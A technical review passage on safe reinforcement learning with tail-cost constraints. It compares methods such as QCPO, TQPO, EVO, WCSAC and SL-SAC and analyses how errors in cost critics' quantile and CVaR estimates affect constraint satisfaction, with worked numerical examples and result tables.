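*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this distribution in a trust-region method called EVO. EVO sets the threshold at the expected cost and fits σ and ξ by maximum likelihood to the sampled costs above it. It requires the expected cost plus a chosen quantile of the fitted excess to stay within the limit. Like QCPO, it therefore limits a quantile, not a CVaR.

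Within each policy update, EVO treats the fitted excess as a constant and uses the ordinary advantage for average cost. If the limit is 25 and the fitted excess is 10, the update keeps the average cost below 15. A heavy tail makes the limit on average cost stricter, but the gradient does not distinguish actions that affect the tail from those that affect only the average.

Gao and colleagues claim to prove that EVO has lower variance than quantile regression methods. When CVaR is estimated from one small batch, though, a generalized Pareto fit may help only slightly. In a batch of 30 episodes with exponentially distributed costs, about 11 costs lie above the mean. Fitting both Pareto parameters to those 11 gives a CVaR estimate at ε = 0.1 with a large-sample standard error of 0.78, compared with 0.80 from averaging the three worst episodes. Most of the potential gain disappears because the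 shape parameter is hard to estimate from 11 values.

EVO enlarges the sample with stored costs from earlier policies, so it is not purely on-policy. It multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the new to the old action probability. This is equivalent to reweighting the cost when estimating an average, but not when estimating a tail, because a cost of 50 with a ratio of 0.5 becomes a cost of 25 that may never have occurred. The correct procedure would keep the cost at 50 and count it as half an observation.

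Two related methods minimise tail risk instead of constraining it. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) uses a separate σ and ξ for the return distribution of each state-action pair, so the tail model is part of the critic. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) estimates the CVaR of cumulative costs directly from episodes. In simulations that included hedging financial options, it could outperform methods based on the empirical distribution of costs. But it computes its gradient by finite differences, which is practical only for policies with few parameters.

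### QCPO's experiments

Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on three navigation tasks built on Safety Gym, with 10 seeds each. A robot collects reward by reaching goals and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches a hazard or another forbidden object. The next goal is predictable in SimpleButtonEnv and appears at random in DynamicEnv, and GremlinEnv adds moving obstacles. The random goals violate the assumption of deterministic dynamics, and episodes with no cost violate the assumption that the cost return has a continuous distribution.

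The cost limit was 15, and the target outage probabilities were 0.1 and 0.2. PPO with a multiplier on expected cost kept average cost near 15, but its episodes exceeded the limit about 35 per cent of the time on SimpleButtonEnv and DynamicEnv and about 30 per cent on GremlinEnv. QCPO's outage probability settled near its target on all three tasks. Further QCPO runs on SimpleButtonEnv and DynamicEnv reached targets of 0.05 and 0.02 but took longer.

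QCPO checks its constraint against measured costs, not the critic's estimates. According to the paper's appendix, it adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using the measured (1−ε)-quantile of 100 collected episodes. If the critic underestimates the tail, the measured quantile stays above the limit and the multiplier keeps rising until the policy is safe enough. The critic affects only the direction and relative size of the policy updates. QCPO's accurate outage probabilities therefore show that this feedback works, but provide little evidence that the learned quantiles were accurate.

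This feedback is also delayed. Each round collects 12,000 steps, or 12 full episodes of 1,000 steps, so unless the algorithm runs additional episodes, the 100 episodes in the estimate come from about eight successive policies.

A comparison in the same appendix gives some support to the Weibull shape. On DynamicEnv, the off-policy WCSAC exceeded its outage targets with its usual normal distribution but met them with a Weibull tail. The comparison measured outages rather than the accuracy of the fit.

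### Tilted quantile gradients

A method can also keep the exact quantile gradient and estimate it from samples. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) does this with TQPO, an algorithm that has no cost critic. TQPO moves a running estimate of the cost quantile part of the way towards each batch's empirical quantile, and uses this estimate to update the multiplier.

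For the policy gradient, TQPO replaces the probability F(z) with an indicator of whether the observed cost exceeded the estimated quantile. It also omits the density in the denominator. Because the density is always positive, this changes the length of the constraint gradient but not its direction, and the multiplier can compensate. The indicator makes the signal noisier, since each action receives a binary value that also depends on all later actions. A cost just above the quantile counts as much as one far above it, which suits a VaR limit but would not suit a CVaR limit.

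The printed update subtracts the multiplier when the cost is at or below the quantile, which would penalise low-cost episodes. Li and colleagues' expression for the quantile gradient implies the opposite sign, and their results suggest that the code uses it. The paper also defines the quantile over the remaining costs from all sampled states. If the code does this too, the estimate includes states near the end of an episode, where little cost remains, so it would usually be lower than the quantile for whole episodes.

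Luo and Delage use a critic to obtain a similar signal for rewards. Their advantage is the expected derivative of a smoothed quantile loss, and their critic takes the risk level as part of the state. Without the smoothing, the expected derivative at level τ is τ − F, the numerator of the exact quantile advantage. Their advantage therefore needs neither QCPO's straight-line approximation nor a fitted density, but it still requires the critic's distribution at the next state to be accurate.

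The "tilt" in TQPO adjusts the multiplier's step size, not the policy gradient. Early in training, the measured quantile can be several times the limit, so the multiplier rises quickly. Once the policy is safe, the gap between the quantile and the limit can be no larger than the limit itself, so the multiplier falls slowly and the policy stays too cautious. TQPO estimates the share of measured quantiles that lie below the limit. When this share is low, TQPO slows increases in the multiplier and speeds up decreases. With the smoothing constant at 0.1 and every estimate above the limit, the step size is 0.09 for increases and 1 for decreases. The tilt shortens the cautious phase, but it also slows the response while the policy is still unsafe.

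Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO on the same three tasks, with the same limit of 15 and five seeds. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit and the average reward.

| Task and target share | QCPO: within limit | QCPO: reward | TQPO: within limit | TQPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleButtonEnv, 90% | 92% | 8.6 | 89% | 16.1 |
| SimpleButtonEnv, 95% | 97% | 2.1 | 95% | 14.2 |
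| DynamicEnv, 90% | 91% | 10.0 | 90% | 14.4 |
| DynamicEnv, 95% | 97% | 3.5 | 94% | 12.5 |
| GremlinEnv, 90% | 92% | 0.33 | 90% | 0.77 |
| GremlinEnv, 95% | 94% | −1.43 | 93% | −0.66 |

TQPO earned more reward than QCPO in every setting. Li and colleagues count closeness to the target as a success, but TQPO's average fell below the target in three of the six settings and QCPO's did in one, each time by at most two percentage points.

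The TQPO paper attributes QCPO's caution to bias in its quantile approximation, but part of the difference in return comes from the multiplier update. At the 95 per cent target on DynamicEnv, the return was 3.5 for QCPO, 5.3 for TQPO without the tilt in its multiplier update, and 12.5 for full TQPO, so most of the gain came from the tilt. On SimpleButtonEnv, TQPO without the tilt had a return of 10.3, and most of the gain came from other differences between the methods. Both methods update their multipliers from measured costs, so the comparison does not show whether a critic or a batch of episodes estimates the quantile more accurately.

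## How critic error changes whether the constraint is met

QCPO and TQPO set their multipliers from measured costs, so a critic that underestimates the tail cannot make them treat an unsafe policy as safe. Other methods, including SDPO and the off-policy WCSAC, take the constraint value from the critic, so an error in the critic's CVaR has the same effect as an error in the limit.

### One wrong estimate in three kinds of update

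Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's true CVaR is 30 and the critic's estimate is 24.

- A Lagrangian method changes λ in proportion to the estimated CVaR minus the limit. With a step size of 0.01, λ falls by 0.01, when it should have risen by 0.05.
- A log barrier with k = 20 subtracts only 0.05 times the CVaR gradient from the reward gradient. It is almost inactive, and the policy can keep trading tail cost for reward.
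- A trust-region method accepts any step that it predicts will raise the CVaR by at most 1. A step that takes the true CVaR from 30 to 31 passes, although a correct estimate would have required a reduction of 5.

If the critic consistently underestimates the CVaR by 6, the Lagrangian method settles where the estimate equals the limit of 25 but the true CVaR is 31. The constraint then appears to be met exactly in the training log. For exponentially distributed costs and ε = 0.1, this raises the share of episodes with a cost above 25 from 3.7 to 7.0 per cent.

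An overestimate of the same size lowers reward. If the true CVaR is 20 and the estimate is 26, λ rises until the true CVaR is 19, which is 6 below the limit of 25. At the optimum, λ is the reward that one more unit of allowed CVaR would bring, so at λ = 0.5 the error lowers reward by about 3 units. With a limit of 5, the same error would make the constraint impossible to satisfy, because even a robot that stood still and incurred no cost would have an estimated CVaR of 6. λ would then grow without bound.

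### Errors in the level and in the gradient

The update uses the critic to estimate both the value of the CVaR and the direction that lowers it. Either can be wrong without the other. For example, if the critic is 6 too low for every state and action, the CVaR estimate is wrong, but the differences between actions are correct.

If the CVaR estimate is correct but every CVaR gradient is half its true length, a Lagrangian method still reaches the right policy, because λ rises to twice the value it would need with the true gradient. A trust-region method doesn't correct for this error, so a step predicted to raise the CVaR by 1 raises it by 2.

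Raising λ cannot correct the direction of the estimated CVaR gradient. If the estimate is less than 90 degrees from the true gradient, a small step against it still lowers the CVaR, though it sacrifices more reward. Beyond 90 degrees, a larger λ makes the violation worse. In the 20-step example with ten atoms, where one-step training put every atom at 0, the critic's gradient is zero, so raising λ has no effect.

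### Why optimisation finds underestimated tails

A critic's errors can average zero over all policies and still be negative for the policy that training selects. Suppose the CVaR limit is 25, ten high-reward policies all have a true CVaR of 30, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 4. Each policy has an 11 per cent chance of an error below −5, which would make it appear to meet the limit. The chance that at least one of the ten appears to meet it is 67 per cent. The policies that do have an average error of −6.9, so their estimates average about 23.

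Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, attribute many constraint violations during training to this kind of selection. Their argument for actor-critic methods compares two small policy updates that aim to reduce cost. One follows the true cost Q and gives policy π. The other follows the critic's estimate Q̂ and gives policy π̂. On average over states,

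Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂)

The first inequality holds because π̂ minimises the estimated cost, and the last because π minimises the true cost. The middle one holds if we assume that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π. Under that assumption, the critic underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy it was used to choose.

Selection has a larger effect when the estimate is noisier. For exponential costs at ε = 0.1, the standard error of a batch's CVaR is 4.4 times that of its mean, so selection should distort a CVaR limit more than an average-cost limit.

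On-policy training partly protects against critic error, because the selected policy generates the next batch, which includes its actual costs. Gao and colleagues still found persistent underestimation in two on-policy methods, CPO and a Lagrangian method with a more elaborate controller. They compared the cost critics' values with averages over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. This comparison covers only average cost and does not isolate the cause of the underestimation, since a critic whose outputs start near zero and catch up slowly would show the same pattern. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimation in the off-policy method SAC-Lagrangian, measured against averages of 100 episodes.

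Fresh data do not correct errors that come from the critic's design. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 100 in 4 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. With ten exact midpoint atoms, its estimated CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 0, while the true value is 40. An optimiser can therefore satisfy the estimated constraint by keeping high-cost episodes below 5 per cent, however high their cost. With one-step targets, it can also spread the risk over many steps, so that the risk at each step is too small to move an atom.

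### The critic lags behind the policy

PPO makes several passes over each batch, but usually computes the advantages and the constraint value only once. In the pseudocode of Hou and colleagues, which is typical, the algorithm collects a batch, computes the cost advantages and updates the multiplier, then alternates policy and critic steps for the remaining passes. The critics' targets use predictions stored when the batch was collected, so by the last pass the policy has changed but the targets still describe the policy that gathered the data.

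A single policy update can raise the CVaR enough to matter before the agent collects any new episodes. In the earlier example, where a shortcut costs 10 and has a probability of 0.05, the CVaR is 5. Raising that probability by a factor of 1.2, the usual upper limit of PPO's clipping interval, raises the CVaR to 6.

The lag also builds up between batches. Suppose the true CVaR rises by 1 per round and each round of training closes a fifth of the critic's remaining gap. The critic's estimate eventually stays 4 below the true CVaR after each round, so λ doesn't begin to rise until the true CVaR is 29 and the estimate reaches the limit of 25. When the policy becomes safer, the critic overestimates the CVaR and λ keeps rising for too long. This lag makes the policy's CVaR swing around the limit, whereas a constant bias changes the value at which it settles.

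### From quantile error to CVaR error

How accurate do the quantiles have to be? Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, bound the CVaR error by the error of the whole quantile curve. Let e(τ) be the true τ-quantile minus the predicted one, and let δ be its root-mean-square value:

δ² = ∫ e(τ)² dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

The CVaR error is then at most δ/√ε. The proof takes three steps:

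1. CVaR is an average of upper quantiles, so the CVaR error is at most (1/ε) ∫ |e(τ)| dτ, with τ running from 1−ε to 1.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that integral is at most √ε times the square root of ∫ e(τ)² dτ over the same range. The CVaR error is therefore at most 1/√ε times this square root.
3. Extending the range to all τ from 0 to 1 can only increase the integral of e(τ)², which becomes δ². This gives δ/√ε.

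The bound is exact when the error is constant over the worst ε fraction of outcomes (the tail) and zero elsewhere. It is loose when errors lie outside the tail, cancel within it, or are concentrated in a small part of it. The following cases use ε = 0.1.

| Error in the predicted quantiles | δ | Bound | Actual CVaR error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 too low in the top tenth only | 1.9 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 too low everywhere | 6 | 19 | 6 |
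| 60 too low in the top hundredth only | 6 | 19 | 6 |
| 6 too low in half the top tenth, 6 too high in the other half | 1.9 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 too low everywhere except the top tenth | 5.7 | 18 | 0 |

The first row matches the example where the true CVaR is 30 and the estimate is 24. A root-mean-square error of 1.9 over the whole curve can produce that gap. Stopping after step 2 gives a tighter bound on the CVaR error, namely the root-mean-square error within the tail. For the second row, this bound is 6 instead of 19.

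To guarantee a true CVaR of at most ℓ, the algorithm can hold the critic's CVaR below the tightened limit

ℓ′ = ℓ − δ/√ε

With ℓ = 25 and δ = 1.9, the formula gives a limit of 19 at ε = 0.1 and 11.6 at ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.1, the limit is no longer positive once δ reaches 7.9. At the same ε, the formula gives a limit of 6 for a critic that is 6 too low everywhere, although 19 would be enough.

Keswani and colleagues did not use the tightened limit in their experiments. They note that it is a worst case and that δ depends on the unknown true distribution. They argue that δ stayed small, citing the critic's training loss, which fell quickly to a low value. But the loss does not measure δ. In the 20-step example, the critic with every atom at 0 misses the whole tail, yet its top atom has a pinball loss of 0.019 because its targets are almost always 0 too. The correct top atom, trained on full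 returns, has a higher loss of 0.088 because the returns themselves vary.

### Gaussian and quantile critics in WCSAC

WCSAC is an off-policy example of the feedback loop. Yang and colleagues tested it with a Gaussian critic and with an IQN. Both versions set the multiplier using the critic's own CVaR estimate, averaged over states in the replay buffer.

Yang and colleagues' simplest test is a game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. In one variant, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is nearly normally distributed. In the other, spies who gain too little in their first five missions must retire, which gives the cost distribution two peaks. They ran 10,000 episodes with each final policy. In the first variant, at ε = 0.1, policies trained with either the normal-distribution critic or the IQN critic kept the CVaR within the limit. In the second, policies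 trained with the normal-distribution critic exceeded the limit, by more as ε fell, while those trained with the IQN critic stayed within it at every ε tested. The IQN policies also moved further below the limit at small ε, so they were more cautious than necessary.

The Safety Gym results are less clear about the tail. The table gives the quantity each version constrained, from 1,000 test episodes over 10 seeds. At ε = 1, CVaR equals the mean.

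| Task and limit | Normal, ε = 1 | IQN, ε = 1 | Normal, ε = 0.5 | IQN, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv, 8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| PointGoal, 25 | 40.4 | 23.4 | 38.3 | 22.6 |
| CarButton, 25 | 65.0 | 24.0 | 63.0 | 20.1 |

The normal version also fails on the two harder tasks at ε = 1, where the tail's shape has no effect, so most of its failure must come from something other than the normal assumption, probably an underestimated mean. Its multiplier quickly fell to a small value while costs stayed far above the limit, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm misclassified the policy as safe. At ε = 0.5, the IQN version was safer but earned less reward, 9.2 against 19.5 on PointGoal and 0.6 against 7.1 on CarButton.

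### Dropping the lowest atoms

COX-Q, the off-policy method from *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, counters underestimation by biasing the critic upwards. It pools and sorts the atoms of several cost critics, then drops the lowest ones. For example, if 10 of 100 pooled atoms are at 10 and the rest are at 0, dropping 20 of the zeros raises the mean from 1 to 1.25.

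When the remaining atoms are used as training targets, this increase repeats with every backup and exaggerates the predicted costs. The share of positive atoms grows from 10 per cent to 12.5, then to about 15.6, and reaches 100 per cent after roughly eleven steps without cost. Truncation also leaves a critic whose atoms are all 0 unchanged, so it cannot restore costs that the critic no longer predicts.

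On simulated walking robots with a speed limit, where costs are immediate and frequent, COX-Q with truncation reached test costs close to zero under a cost limit of 5. On five navigation tasks with sparse costs and a limit of 10, the method still pooled atoms but dropped none, because truncation could suppress learning. Instead, it used a CVaR-based upper bound on cost for the policy and multiplier. Each benchmark used 10 seeds. Early in training on the navigation tasks, the critics underestimated costs and the policy exceeded the limit. The paper identifies this underestimation, rather than exploration, as the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

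A driving test on three traffic scenarios used a cost limit of 0.01, one training run per method and 2,000 test episodes. At an intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions, compared with 18 for a version with a different exploration rule and 33 for SAC-Lagrangian. On the overtaking task, COX-Q had 99 collisions and the other version had 97, but the car failed to reach its goal in 887 episodes with the other version and in none with COX-Q. Both versions used the pooled quantile critics, so comparing them tests the exploration rule and gives little evidence about how accurately the critics estimate the cost tail.

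### Overestimates that never meet the data

When the critic underestimates the cost of a region, the policy visits it and collects data showing that the estimate is too low. An overestimate can last because the policy avoids the region and doesn't collect the data that would correct it.

McCarthy and colleagues give an off-policy example in a small maze with two routes to the goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The guard appears in 10 or 15 per cent of episodes, so only the long route is acceptable with a limit of 5 and ε = 0.05. The average cost of the short route is 3.8 or 4.7, so an average-cost method may take it, and SAC-Lagrangian did in every run.

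WCSAC often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that its critic overestimated the cost of the long route, though they do not report the critic's estimates. Their method, ORAC, explores with a separate policy that chooses actions using optimistic estimates of reward and cost CVaR. It trains the target policy and the multiplier as WCSAC does. The table shows how many of the 10 seeds found the long route and the average number of steps this took, counting each failure as 500,000 steps.

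| Chance of a guard | WCSAC: seeds | WCSAC: steps | ORAC: seeds | ORAC: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 308,000 | 10 | 230,000 |
| 10% | 3 | 425,000 | 8 | 263,000 |

Differences were smaller in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, where the limit was 10. On PointButton1 at ε = 0.5, the measured CVaR was 9.6 for ORAC and 11.9 for WCSAC. At ε = 0.25, both exceeded the limit, with 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC, so better exploration did not reliably keep the CVaR within the limit. In CityLearn, a simulation of a building with random power cuts, both kept the CVaR at ε = 0.05 below the limit of 720, and ORAC earned more reward (−1,299 versus −1,418).

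PPO cannot copy this design directly, because the cost returns would describe the explorer's behaviour.

### Setting the multiplier from measured episodes

The most direct fix is to measure the constrained quantity from real episodes and use the critic only for advantages. QCPO does this on-policy for a VaR limit, as do Hou and colleagues for an average-cost limit. For CVaR, Keswani and colleagues test it off-policy in their algorithm, SL-SAC, which updates the multiplier from the measured CVaR of recent episodes. They point out that WCSAC's multiplier stays too low whenever its critic underestimates the tail.

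With 30 episodes, exponential costs and a true CVaR of 25 at ε = 0.1, the measured CVaR has a standard error of 6, as large as the critic's error in the running example. A slowly changing multiplier averages this noise over many batches, reducing it to about 1.3 after 20 batches from similar policies. Averaging does not reduce a constant critic bias of 6. It also doesn't remove the measured CVaR's small downward bias, so a policy constrained using the measured CVaR would settle at a true CVaR of about 26.

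SL-SAC's average cost was below the limit of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, over five seeds. WCSAC, with an IQN critic, met the same limit on nine tasks and had a lower cost than SL-SAC on three. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the multiplier, because SL-SAC also trains its reward critics differently. The reported costs are also averages, although both methods constrained the CVaR at ε = 0.5.

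Updating the multiplier from a measured cost level does not correct the critic's error in the policy gradient. If the critic misses a rare cost, the multiplier rises without changing the policy. Some implementations, including that of Hou and colleagues, rescale cost advantages to a standard deviation of 1 in each batch. The rising multiplier would then amplify the critic's remaining noise, and reward would fall with no gain in safety.

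### Margins and pessimistic critics

A safety margin lowers the limit that the algorithm enforces. It requires no change to the critic and would work with any of the updates above, but the designer has to know roughly how large the error is. The δ/√ε margin was not tested in the paper that derived it. A fixed margin also reduces reward throughout training, even when the critic is accurate.

Pessimistic ensembles are meant to scale the margin with the critic's uncertainty. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound. Hou and colleagues tried a related idea on-policy in BCPPO, which trains five critics of average cost and adds their standard deviation, multiplied by a coefficient, to the cost advantage. With the paper's default settings, the coefficient is about 0.0022. A standard deviation of 10 cost units therefore changes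 the advantage by about 0.02, which is unlikely to affect the policy much unless the advantages are tiny. The term also has no effect while the Lagrange multiplier is zero.

On each of five tasks, with five seeds per task, no other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO. The other methods included PPO with a 32-quantile cost critic and PPO weighted towards the worst sampled episodes. This criterion is lenient, since having either the highest return or the lowest CVaR on a task is enough to meet it.

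An ensemble also does not reveal errors that its members share. BCPPO's critics learn from the same batches and targets. If no severe episode occurs in the batch, all five can give similar cost estimates that are too low.

Gao and colleagues' MICE is a second on-policy form of pessimism, again for average cost. It stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, and adds an artificial cost to the critic's targets in similar states. The weight on this artificial cost rises when the critic's estimate is below the discounted cost of sampled trajectories and falls when it is above. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations with comparable reward. The update also multiplies the weight by γⁿ after n updates, which is 0.007 at γ = 0.99 and n = 500, so the correction fades even if the critic still underestimates cost. The stored states could help with a rare cost that was sampled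 earlier but that the critic no longer predicts, but not with one that has yet to occur.

### Recalibration on held-out episodes

Recalibration measures the critic's error on episodes it has not trained on and uses it to correct the estimate. The simplest version multiplies the critic's CVaR by the average ratio of measured to predicted CVaR over recent batches. If the critic predicts 24 and the measured CVaR is 30, the factor is 1.25. This fails if the critic predicts 0, and the factor goes out of date as the policy changes.

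The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula allows a safer version. Take the VaR from the critic as the threshold η, then compute the excess from N new episodes:

η + (1/ε) · (1/N) · Σ (Cᵢ − η)⁺

As with SRCPO's thresholds, a wrong η can only make the estimate too high on average, provided η does not depend on the episodes used to compute the excess over it. In on-policy training, the next batch meets this condition if the algorithm computes η before training the critic on that batch, so the method needs no extra episodes. The critic can even be out of date, since no fixed η makes the estimate too low on average.

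Suppose costs are exponential, the true CVaR is 30 and every upper quantile of the critic is 20 per cent too low. The critic's own CVaR estimate is then 24. If the formula takes only the VaR from the critic, it gives 31.1 on average, a slight overestimate instead of a dangerous underestimate.

SDPO, QCPO and RAC do not recalibrate their critics in this way, so their results do not show how well recalibration would work on-policy. Recalibration would also leave the critic's gradient uncorrected. With 30 episodes, the standard error in this example is about 9, which is tolerable for a multiplier that averages over many batches but too large for a trust-region check on a single update.
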